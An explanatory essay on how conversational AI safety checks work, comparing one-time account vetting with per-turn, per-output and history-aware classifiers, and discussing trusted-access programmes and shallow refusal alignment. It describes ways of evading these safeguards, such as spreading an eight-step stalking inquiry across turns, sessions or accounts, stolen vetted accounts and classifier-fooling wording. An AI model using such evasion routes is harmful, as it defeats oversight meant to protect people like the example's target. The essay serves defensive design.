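# Checking once or checking every output: when safety decisions are made in conversational AI

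## What a chatbot safety check decides, how often, and from how much history

A chatbot combines a large language model, which writes text a fragment at a time, with software that carries messages between the model and its users. Companies build safety checks into that software. A safety check is any step that can change what a user receives. It may let an answer through, block it, cut it off halfway, add cautionary instructions for the model, send the request to a weaker model or mark the account for closer review. Models also learn in training to refuse some requests, but the model writes those refusals itself. A safety check works alongside the model, and its operator can adjust it without retraining the model.

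Operators can make a safety decision once, when they approve an account or when a conversation opens, and rely on it afterward. This is a single-gate check. Or they can decide again for every answer, even several times within one answer. They also have to choose how much of the earlier conversation goes into each decision. This choice is separate from how often they check, because a system can check every answer without keeping track of what came before. People often treat the two as a single choice because "continuous checking" sounds as though it must include that tracking.

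Take a user who wants to find out where a particular woman lives. She is not a public figure; call her Anna. The user knows her name and never asks for her address. Over eight turns (a turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it) he asks a chatbot with web search for:

1. the town where Anna's employer has its office;
2. the running club whose published results include her name;
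3. the place where that club meets;
4. the primary school whose summer fair she helped to organise;
5. the area from which that school takes its pupils;
6. the year in which she moved house;
7. the streets in that area where houses changed hands that year;
8. whichever of those streets is closest to the club's meeting place.

After the eighth answer, he has narrowed the location to one short street and has fair reason to think she lives there. A parent new to the town could have asked several of these questions. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) call this pattern "aggregation leakage" and list it among five ways in which individually acceptable turns can add up to an unacceptable conversation.

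### One message, from sign-up to later review

The earliest place for a safety check is account approval, before the user can send a message. At this point the operator can judge only the person, by identity, employer and stated purpose. Trusted access, in which an operator vets users and then gives them looser safeguards, begins here. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example in which one underlying model went to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer.

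The next place for a check is the start of a session, which is one conversation from its first message until the user closes or abandons it. A check here usually chooses settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and refuses requests more readily from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Software can fix either setting when the session starts and leave it unchanged afterwards.

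Suppose the user has reached question four, about the school fair. A check can process the incoming message before the model starts to answer. OpenAI scans the messages in all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier works out whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk responses. This arrangement is called a cascade. A check that uses little compute handles all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. Question four would go no further than the first tier, whatever the user's purpose, because it concerns none of these subjects. How often a check runs and how much history it reads matter only if it covers the right subject, so in Anna's case, suppose the operator has also trained a classifier on privacy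 harms.

The model then writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the user usually watches them appear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a check built at Anthropic that evaluates those tokens in batches while the model is still producing them. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. If the pattern suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then blocks or resumes the answer. Without a pause, the user receives some of the answer before it is blocked. When a check stops a request midway, Anthropic still charges the customer for the tokens already streamed.

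The last kind of check is review after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which the company uses to monitor computer use and potentially harmful hacking. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to look for conduct that breaks the rules "only in aggregate". This review comes too late to withhold the name of the school, but it can still lead to a warning or a closed account.

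Operators also differ in what they do when a check fires. Anthropic can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every request, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. With Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the system sends a flagged request to a fallback model, Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer, but from a model with less biological capability.

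### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most of these checks use a safety classifier, a model separate from the one that writes the answer. It gives a piece of text a score, for example between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that harm is more likely. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on anything above it. With a threshold of 0.7, a question about a school fair that scores 0.1 goes through. If a parent asks the same question and it scores 0.8, the system blocks a harmless request, a false positive. If somebody asks outright for Anna's home address and the request scores 0.6, it goes through, a false negative.

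Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake, blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones, but increases the other. Only a better classifier reduces both, so operators choose which mistake they would rather make. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic was far more willing to block harmless requests with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It deliberately set them to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and has since said that it can adjust the margin's size and made it larger for Fable 5 than for previous models. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained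 a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags. Readers often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different. Suppose a check with a false positive rate of 0.1% screens a million harmless messages and a hundred harmful ones, and catches ninety of the harmful ones. It also flags a thousand harmless messages, so about eleven in every twelve flags are wrong. Even an excellent classifier can produce this result when harmful messages are rare.

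To compare two classifiers without depending on a choice of threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, a detector might score three harmful messages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three harmless scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The harmful message therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

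AUROC measures how well a detector ranks the cases in one particular test set, and a detector can score high for reasons unrelated to risk. Mishra and colleagues found an example in CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 test conversations. Every conversation that counted as a positive case of gradually accumulating risk had three user messages and every negative case had one, so a detector that only counts messages scores a perfect 1.0. They gave each of their own test conversations, harmful or harmless, eight user messages.

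### How often, and with how much history

A check's frequency is how often a person or system makes the decision, which may be once per account, once per session, at every turn, for every output or for every batch of tokens. Its history is the information used in the decision, which may be one message, the current exchange (the output and the input that produced it), the whole conversation so far, or other conversations as well. Most combinations of frequency and history are possible, and the table gives an example where one is useful.

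| When the check runs | One message or output alone | The current exchange | The conversation so far | Other conversations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per account, until someone reopens it | – | – | – | A stricter setting for an account with a record of flagged requests |
| Once per session | A judgement on the opening message, which then stands | – | – | A warning carried over from an earlier session |
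| Every turn | An input classifier on each new prompt | A classifier on each prompt and its finished reply | The session score of Mishra and colleagues, updated each turn | A per-turn check that also receives signals from past sessions |
| Every batch of tokens | An output-only classifier | The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues | The same kind of classifier, given the full transcript | – |
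| After the session | – | – | Review of one finished transcript | Anthropic's hierarchical summaries |

The table has no column for vetting new customers, because the evidence for that comes from outside any conversation. The two middle columns are also less distinct than a table can show. Chat software typically sends the earlier transcript to the model again with each new message, so "the input that produced the output" can mean the last question or the whole conversation, depending on what the operator passes to the classifier. The amount of history can also vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has expanded the context of its monitoring systems for high-risk users, and its system card mentions a safeguard named "safety context" that combines signals from several conversations.

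A little notation shows why frequency cannot stand in for history. Mishra and colleagues write *g(tᵢ)* for a risk score computed from turn *i* alone, and *G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁)* for a score computed from turn *i* given all the turns before it. Risk has accumulated, on their definition, when three conditions hold together:

- the session as a whole breaks the policy;
- the highest value of *g* over all the turns stays below the turn threshold *τ*;
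- some history-aware function *G* reaches the session threshold *θ* at one turn or more.

Both functions run once per turn and differ only in their inputs. If the highest of Anna's eight turn scores is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, computing *g* more often will not trigger an alarm.

*NEXUS* (2026), which presents a safety system for AI agents that use software tools, tests the same point with 120 multi-step sessions written for the experiment. In 95 of them, the steps led up to an unsafe action, for example by moving data out piece by piece or gradually widening the agent's permissions. The other 25 were legitimate. When the system judged each turn independently, it caught none of the 95 critical turns. It caught all 95 when it also kept running records of which entities the session had exposed, which permissions it had gathered, how many unsafe attempts it had contained and how much cost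 it had run up. The system wrongly stopped none of the legitimate sessions in either run.

Real traffic is unlikely to produce a result as clean as 0 against 95. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, around the kind of failure that the four records address, and only 25 of the sessions were legitimate. Zero errors in 25 is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 13%. The result still demonstrates the mechanism clearly, because the number of decisions per session was the same in both runs.

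This also happens in deployed products. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and can pause a conversation when it finds a serious one. Some requests reach the model through an API without a persistent conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each of these requests and can raise alerts, but it cannot join them into one trajectory. It therefore checks each request without the previous ones, and cannot automatically pause the conversation.

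Conversely, a safety check can use the full history but make only one decision, as when a reviewer reads a complete transcript a week after the conversation.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The classic statement in favour of frequent checking is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Computers had begun to serve many users at once, and the paper gave eight design principles for keeping their files separate. The third, complete mediation, reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A user who opened a file on Monday must be checked again before opening it on Tuesday, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request.

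Repeating a check takes time, so engineers have long wanted to store the answer and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to examine such proposals sceptically, and said that if someone's authority changes, the system must systematically update the remembered results. They also wrote that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings", so a violation is a reason to review the design and see whether the problem matters. A single-gate check is a remembered result in this sense, so by their standard it is suspect, but it is defensible if authority stays the same or if the stored decision is reliably updated when authority changes.

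Applying complete mediation to chatbots takes some care. A check on file access consults a list of which users may read which files. No such list exists for sentences a model has not yet written, so a classifier has to estimate whether a user may have them. A second gap is that the principle specifies how often to check, but not how much history each check should consider. In Anna's case, the user has the same account and the same right to ask about schools and streets at turn 8 as at turn 1, so a system following complete mediation literally would confirm and grant his permission eight times. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a related problem, that someone might work out protected facts from statistics and indexes without direct access to the data, but they left content-based protection outside their tutorial.

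Three years earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described the component that would do the checking. Anderson and a panel of specialists were advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The threat that worried them was a malicious user with every right to be logged in. Their answer was the reference monitor, which validates each reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

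- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the tests must be demonstrably complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

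Anderson applied the list of requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and the system failed. Most of it ran with its memory checks suspended, which violated the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

Chatbot checks meet these requirements unevenly. Always invoking the check is mostly a matter of engineering, but an operator may do it in some products and not others. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in one of its older interfaces because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Resistance to tampering is less clear-cut, since users cannot edit a classifier but can sometimes word a request so that it returns the wrong verdict. Anthropic says this happens. The size requirement is the hardest to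 meet. A classifier adapted from a language model is far too large to analyze completely, so its builders hire people to attack it and count the successes. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of such attacks on their systems. Anderson wrote that hired attackers can reveal flaws, but that if they fail, the system's security remains unknown.

### What each check has to go on at turns 1, 4 and 8

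The Anna example can be repeated with a classifier trained on privacy harms at every point in the system. Account approval uses only what the user supplied when he signed up. The operator made that decision before turn 1, and it is unchanged at turn 8. A check that runs once, on the opening message, receives Anna's name and a question about her employer's town. It does not run again at turn 4 or turn 8.

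A classifier that checks each message on its own receives the same input at turn 1. At turn 4 it receives Anna's name and a mention of a school fair, which might score a little higher. At turn 8 it receives a question about which of "those streets" is closest to a meeting place, without Anna's name or the names of the streets. The classifier may well give this message its lowest score of the conversation, even though answering it does the most damage.

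Adding the model's reply doesn't help much. An exchange classifier limited to the current turn would receive only a town at turn 1, a school's name at turn 4 and a street's name at turn 8. If it runs on batches of tokens, it can stop the answer before the street's name is complete, but a street name in reply to a question about distances gives it little reason to.

A check that reads the whole conversation so far has no extra information at turn 1. By turn 4 it has an employer, a club, a meeting place and a school, all linked to one named private person. The user could be a stalker or an old friend planning a visit, so an operator who intervenes here will interrupt some old friends. At turn 8 the check has the entire chain, and a good classifier should rate it as high risk. But the user already has the first seven answers, including a short list of streets, so blocking the eighth only keeps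 him from narrowing that list to one street.

He can also spread the questions over eight sessions. A check limited to the current conversation then covers only one question at a time, and only a check that draws on his other conversations covers the whole sequence. If he opens eight accounts, even that check fails unless the operator can link them. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model for hacking, where a user may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Review after the fact covers nothing at turns 1, 4 or 8. A day later it may cover the whole sequence, and the operator can close the account, but the user will already know the street.

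## The case for deciding once and relying on that decision

Vetting would have done little to protect Anna, because the man looking for her could have passed an identity check. Only his later questions showed the danger. But in some fields, the wording of a request gives almost no sign of danger, and the risk depends almost entirely on who sent it. The case for deciding once is strongest in those fields, and cybersecurity is the clearest example.

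### Identical requests from different people

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weak points before a criminal finds them. She might ask a chatbot for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. A criminal might send exactly the same words. Anthropic lists exploit development, password attacks and similar work among the things Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block, in a category it calls "high-risk dual use". Professionals do all of this during legitimate tests, and Anthropic says the legitimate work is distinguished by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company therefore chose to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better controls for limiting access to "known good actors".

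Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 people ask for an exploit, that 100 of them are attackers, and that attackers and defenders word their requests identically. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both groups the same scores, so its AUROC is 0.5, and running it on every message or every token does not raise that. The operator can refuse all 2,000 people or serve them all. If the operator instead vets them, and the vetting approves 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, it lets in 1,710 defenders and five attackers. About one approved user in 340 is then an attacker, compared with one in 20 before. Real attackers will sometimes reveal themselves in what they write, so identical wording is the extreme case. But the closer a field comes to it, the less an operator gains by rereading messages.

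Vetting can also use better evidence than a classifier gets, since a classifier has only a moment and whatever the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals who want looser safeguards, the company aims to decide in two days on its lowest tier of access and in two weeks on the next. For that second tier, a penetration-testing firm must show something like a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An attacker could fake this evidence, but that would take far more work than typing "I am authorised to test this server".

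Biology has the same difficulty. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives this example and adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to let many more everyday health questions through. The text of those questions is enough to distinguish them from weapons work. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic proposed trusted access for those fields instead of a better classifier.

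The argument applies only to requests that fall between those Anthropic wants blocked for every user and those it wants allowed for every user, because only there does the decision depend on who is asking. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to always block help with ransomware and the sabotage of power systems, since attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. It intends them to always allow patching and log analysis.

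### Opening a file once

Operating systems have relied on single checks for half a century. On Unix, the family that includes Linux and macOS, a program must open a file through the kernel, the core of the system, before reading it. The kernel checks whether the file's permissions allow the user to read it. If they do, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The program passes this number with each later read, and the kernel confirms that it belongs to a file the program has opened for reading, but does not check the permissions again. A program that reads a one-gigabyte file four kilobytes at a time makes about 250,000 reads after one permission check. If the owner withdraws permission halfway through, the program can keep reading until it closes the file.

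This falls short of complete mediation, but programmers came to depend on it. Early versions of the Network File System, which lets one computer use files stored on another, kept no record of open files, so the server had to check permission at every read. That would have broken programs that open a file and then remove their own permission to it. The 1995 specification of version 3 therefore advised servers to let a file's owner read it regardless of its permissions.

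Capability systems take the idea further. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966. It came to mean an unforgeable token that identifies an object and lists what the holder may do with it. The system accepts the token without checking who the holder is. This makes it easy to delegate narrowly, since a program that has to print one file can receive a token for that file only.

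Access granted by tokens is hard to revoke, because an owner who has handed them out may not know how many copies exist or who has them. David Redell worked out a remedy in a 1974 thesis. Each token points to an intermediate record, and the record points to the object, so deleting the record disables every copy at once. But the system then has to go through the record at every use, which brings back a small check on each access, though one that takes much less work than deciding the user's rights afresh. Tokens with an expiry date avoid the central record, but a token in the wrong hands keeps working until that date.

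These precedents only partly support vetting. A file descriptor covers one file and one kind of access, and it normally disappears when the program ends, whereas approval for cybersecurity work lasts for months and covers whatever the user asks.

### The gap between check and use

Engineers call the underlying weakness the time-of-check to time-of-use gap: a system confirms that a condition holds, then later acts as though it still does. In the standard example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a certain file, then opens the file by name. The user swaps the file for a link to the system's password file between the two steps, so the program opens the password file instead. The usual fix is to have the kernel check and open the file in one step, with the user's own privileges, and to use the resulting file descriptor from then on. A single check can therefore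 be enough to close a very short gap, if it is bound to the thing it covers.

With account approval the gap can last for months. Take Ben, a tester at a small security firm:

- **1 March.** A chatbot operator vets the firm and approves it, and the firm's administrator gives Ben a login.
- **14 April, 09:00.** The firm dismisses Ben. He no longer has authority to test its clients' systems, but his login still works.
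- **14 April, 21:00.** Ben asks for an exploit against one of those clients. The system relies on the approval from March and answers.
- **16 April, 10:05.** The firm notices and reports him, and the operator withdraws his access.
- **16 April, 12:00.** A coding platform that keeps its own copy of the approvals refreshes it, and stops accepting his requests.

The gap between check and use is 44 days. For most of that time it did no harm, because Ben was still entitled to his access. The danger lasted 51 hours, from his dismissal until the last stored copy changed. For just over 49 of those hours, people failed to notice or act. The stale copy accounted for the rest, just under two hours. That delay is modelled on the coding tool company Cursor, which, according to its *Cyber Safeguards*, rechecks every two hours whether Anthropic has approved a customer's application. The timeline assumes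 that these checks would also pick up withdrawals.

Rechecking more often helps only if the recheck can detect the change. If the operator had vetted the firm again on 15 April, it would have found the same registration and accreditation as before, because the change was in Ben's position.

When a recheck or an expiry date addresses the right fact, its effect is easy to calculate. Anthropic requires customers on its lowest cybersecurity tier to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect, at least every seven days. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for up to seven days, and for three and a half on average. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer accept API keys.

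The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same problem for office networks in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert, Mitchell and Connelly, 2020). Under zero trust, an organisation gives nobody access merely for being on its internal network. NIST recommends granting access to each resource one session at a time. The organisation evaluates trust before granting access, but it may have done so only "sometime recently" rather than immediately before each transaction. This gives some support to deciding once, because even a zero-trust system can rely on an earlier evaluation.

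But NIST also recommends re-evaluating trust continually during a session, and making the user log in or obtain authorisation again when policy requires it. Triggers might include the passage of time, a request for a new resource, a change to a resource or unusual behaviour. NIST leaves it to the organisation to balance security against availability, usability and cost. In its design, a policy engine makes the decision, and a separate enforcement point monitors the connection to the resource and can cut it off. The full decision can therefore be fairly rare even though enforcement is constant. NIST was writing about staff who use their employer's systems, where a list of entitlements normally exists. For chatbots, its approach would presumably combine a recent approval with a mechanism that can interrupt it. This would be weaker than judging every sentence afresh, but stronger than a single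 check that is never revisited.

### What the current programmes relax

By June 2026, leading AI companies were converging on "selective access" for their most capable cybersecurity models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had begun in April. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

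Access is still restricted, but the way to get it is now more formal. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams and life scientists to separate verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 still shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2, so approval mostly changes the safeguards. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks.

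| Programme or tier | Who can apply | What approval relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Blocks on work such as malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Blocks on authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
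| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Blocks on authorised attacks against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Refusals on more of the general models, with access to specialised cyber models |

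Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards less than the label "trusted access" might suggest. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue customers on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On its newest and strongest models, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue customers get the same safeguards as the general public. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards in September 2026, it planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to Blue customers after a first group of testers. It is still working on that, and for now only Red customers get reduced refusals on Astra.

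Approval also has no effect until someone turns the access on. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the control is off by default in OpenAI's coding app. A program that uses the more recent models has to include a setting with each request to get the looser treatment. This works rather like a capability, in that OpenAI decides once whether the customer is entitled to the access, and the customer claims it only when the work calls for it.

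### Which checks stay on for vetted users

None of these programmes is a pure single gate, with no further safety decision after approval.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval e-mail that its recipient posted online, promises that dual-use work such as basic penetration testing "will no longer be blocked by default" and includes a note on ongoing monitoring. In every tier of the current programme, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval for cybersecurity work does not change its biology safeguards. Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block some permitted work, so the classifiers are evidently still running on their messages. It also retains their data by default, and people review what the automated systems flag.

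OpenAI went further with Daybreak Blue, at least at first. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the system-level guardrails that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. That sounds close to a pure gate. But the company also tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login:

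- GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5%.
- The same model with Blue access completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under Red, completed 95.0%.

These advanced requests are the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the test is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. Removing the external check made almost no difference on these requests because the model still had its trained refusals, which apply to every message. OpenAI had to train a different model for vetting to make a difference in this work.

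GPT-5.6-Cyber, when used by a Red customer, therefore comes closest to a single gate in these programmes. OpenAI still lists monitoring among its controls there, along with identity verification, account security, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Anthropic's closest case is a customer exempt from data retention, because the company does not keep that customer's prompts for later review. Anthropic is building a system to close that gap by running automated monitoring on prompts stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

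In practice, approval happens once per account and determines how strict the later checks will be. It settles whether a person may do dual-use work at all, which is hard to judge from text, and leaves the cruder questions to software. The two companies have these customers' documents, contracts and, in some cases, government reviews, yet they still do not rely on approval alone. Caution about liability may partly explain this, but there are also good objections to relying only on approval.

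### Stolen accounts and changed purposes

Anyone who takes over a vetted account inherits its approval. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, calls this the "most obvious way" into a trusted-access programme. OpenAI therefore requires individual customers to sign in with a hardware security key, which is a physical device. A passkey stored in software does not qualify. A stolen password is useless without the key, and reselling an account is harder because the seller has to hand over the device too. The key only establishes who signed in, so it offers no protection if that person then lends the laptop to a colleague.

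The problem is larger with organisations, because the operator vets the firm, which then chooses its users. Anthropic's Defense Access tier has no default limit on users, and an administrator can add more without a new application. Red Team Access is stricter, allowing the firm to add only members of the team named in its application. If the firm exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Access can be revoked this way without human judgement because software can count users reliably.

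A vetted firm could also pass on its access by building a product with it. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI has a partner scheme for security companies with their own clients, and according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, only the approved partner has access to the underlying models. A holder of one of Dennis and Van Horn's tokens could give a copy away. Vetted firms' contracts forbid sharing access, but the operator has to notice if a firm does it anyway.

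Changes of purpose are harder to deal with, because vetting establishes at best what an applicant intended on the day. The application form in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires customers to promise that, for as long as they take part, they will keep to approved uses and maintain controls against misuse by their own staff, such as periodic reviews of who has access. In Ben's case, the review would have had to happen on the day he left, rather than at the end of the quarter, to close the gap. The promise also gives the operator a legal remedy after a breach, but it doesn't help the operator detect one.

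Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This need to see misconduct is the most serious difficulty with deciding only once. An operator that wants to revoke approval for misconduct must keep monitoring after giving approval, or rely on victims or the press to report it.

### When the operator cannot verify the deciding fact

Vetting also depends on facts that somebody can establish, but it can require predictions that no certificate can settle. For example, Anthropic explained in an earlier October version of its programme page that it considers whether an applicant's capabilities might be diverted to others and whether someone could compel the applicant to give access.

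Even a simple fact about the present can be impossible to check, as Anthropic found in June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately, that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after suspending it.

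Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to update remembered decisions whenever a user's authority changed. In June the authority of every foreign user changed at once, although none of them had done anything to cause it. Anthropic could not update only those users' stored decisions because it had no reliable record of which users were foreign. A gate can apply only the criteria for which its operator has collected evidence, and governments can add criteria at short notice.

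Checking every output would have done no better. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula contains no evidence of the user's nationality. The language of the request is a poor clue, since many Americans write in Spanish and many foreigners write in English. Anthropic lacked a more thorough check of the account, so the episode is a reason to replace the gate it had with a better one.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need internal controls for establishing users' nationality. Anthropic's current identity check for individual applicants to the cybersecurity programme would only partly meet that need, because it accepts driving licences as well as passports, and an ordinary US licence does not show its holder's nationality.

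## The case for checking every output

Vetting determines who may ask, and a prompt check comes later, but both happen before the answer exists. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search to "tell me about Anna". The same prompt could produce an answer about her running times or one that includes her home address, depending on which pages the search returns and on chance in the model's choice of words.

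If two in every hundred answers to this prompt include the address, a prompt check can either block all hundred, losing 98 harmless answers, or let all hundred through. A perfect output check would block only the two. A better prompt classifier could not separate those two from the rest, because whether an answer includes the address is not determined until the model writes it.

Checking every output has less of an advantage when the prompt alone shows that an answer would be harmful. If someone asks outright for a nerve agent recipe, almost any answer other than a refusal is harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an open classifier for model output, notes that in typical collections of responses, nearly every harmful one is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. A high score on such a collection is poor evidence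 that output checks add anything. A fair test needs responses that start out alike but differ in whether they later become harmful.

### When a refusal depends on its first few words

A model can also refuse on its own, in principle at any point in a response, since it computes each token afresh. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the very start of a response largely determined whether the models of the time refused. They called this problem shallow safety alignment.

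Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to a set of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base version of the model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Those five words had nearly the same effect as safety training because text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to provide what was asked for.

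They also compared the two versions token by token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ. On harmful answers, the safety-trained model and the base model differed a great deal in the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so a trained model that did not refuse at the start was unlikely to refuse later. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more often the model completed it, with the rate rising from near zero to over half.

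A refusal like this is close to a single-gate check, made in the model's opening words. Qi and colleagues traced the problem to how companies train models. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to help and then refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon starts refusing every risky request from the first words, so it almost never produces a bad opening that it could learn to recover from.

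Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and training methods have advanced since then. Qi and colleagues themselves had some success by adding training examples in which an answer begins badly and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with standard direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, well past any opening apology, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

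*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's internal activations carry a signal of harm deep into an answer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there, and it became clearer as the harmful answer got longer. The information needed for a late refusal is apparently present even in models that don't use it.

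So the argument from shallow refusals is weaker than it was in 2024, although these experiments do not establish how deep refusals go in the largest commercial models. Those models refuse most harmful requests unaided. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of harmful single-turn requests across 16 policy areas without classifiers. Fable 5 scored 96.94% with its classifiers on, a difference within the margin of error. Its classifiers concentrate on a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, so they made no measurable difference across the full range of harmful requests. The remaining 3% is a reason to check outputs more broadly, but it also shows that a frequent check achieves little outside the subjects it covers.

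### Judging an unfinished answer

If a classifier had to read the whole answer before the user saw any of it, the user would be looking at an empty screen while they waited. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore argues for a streaming check, which scores the answer as the model writes it.

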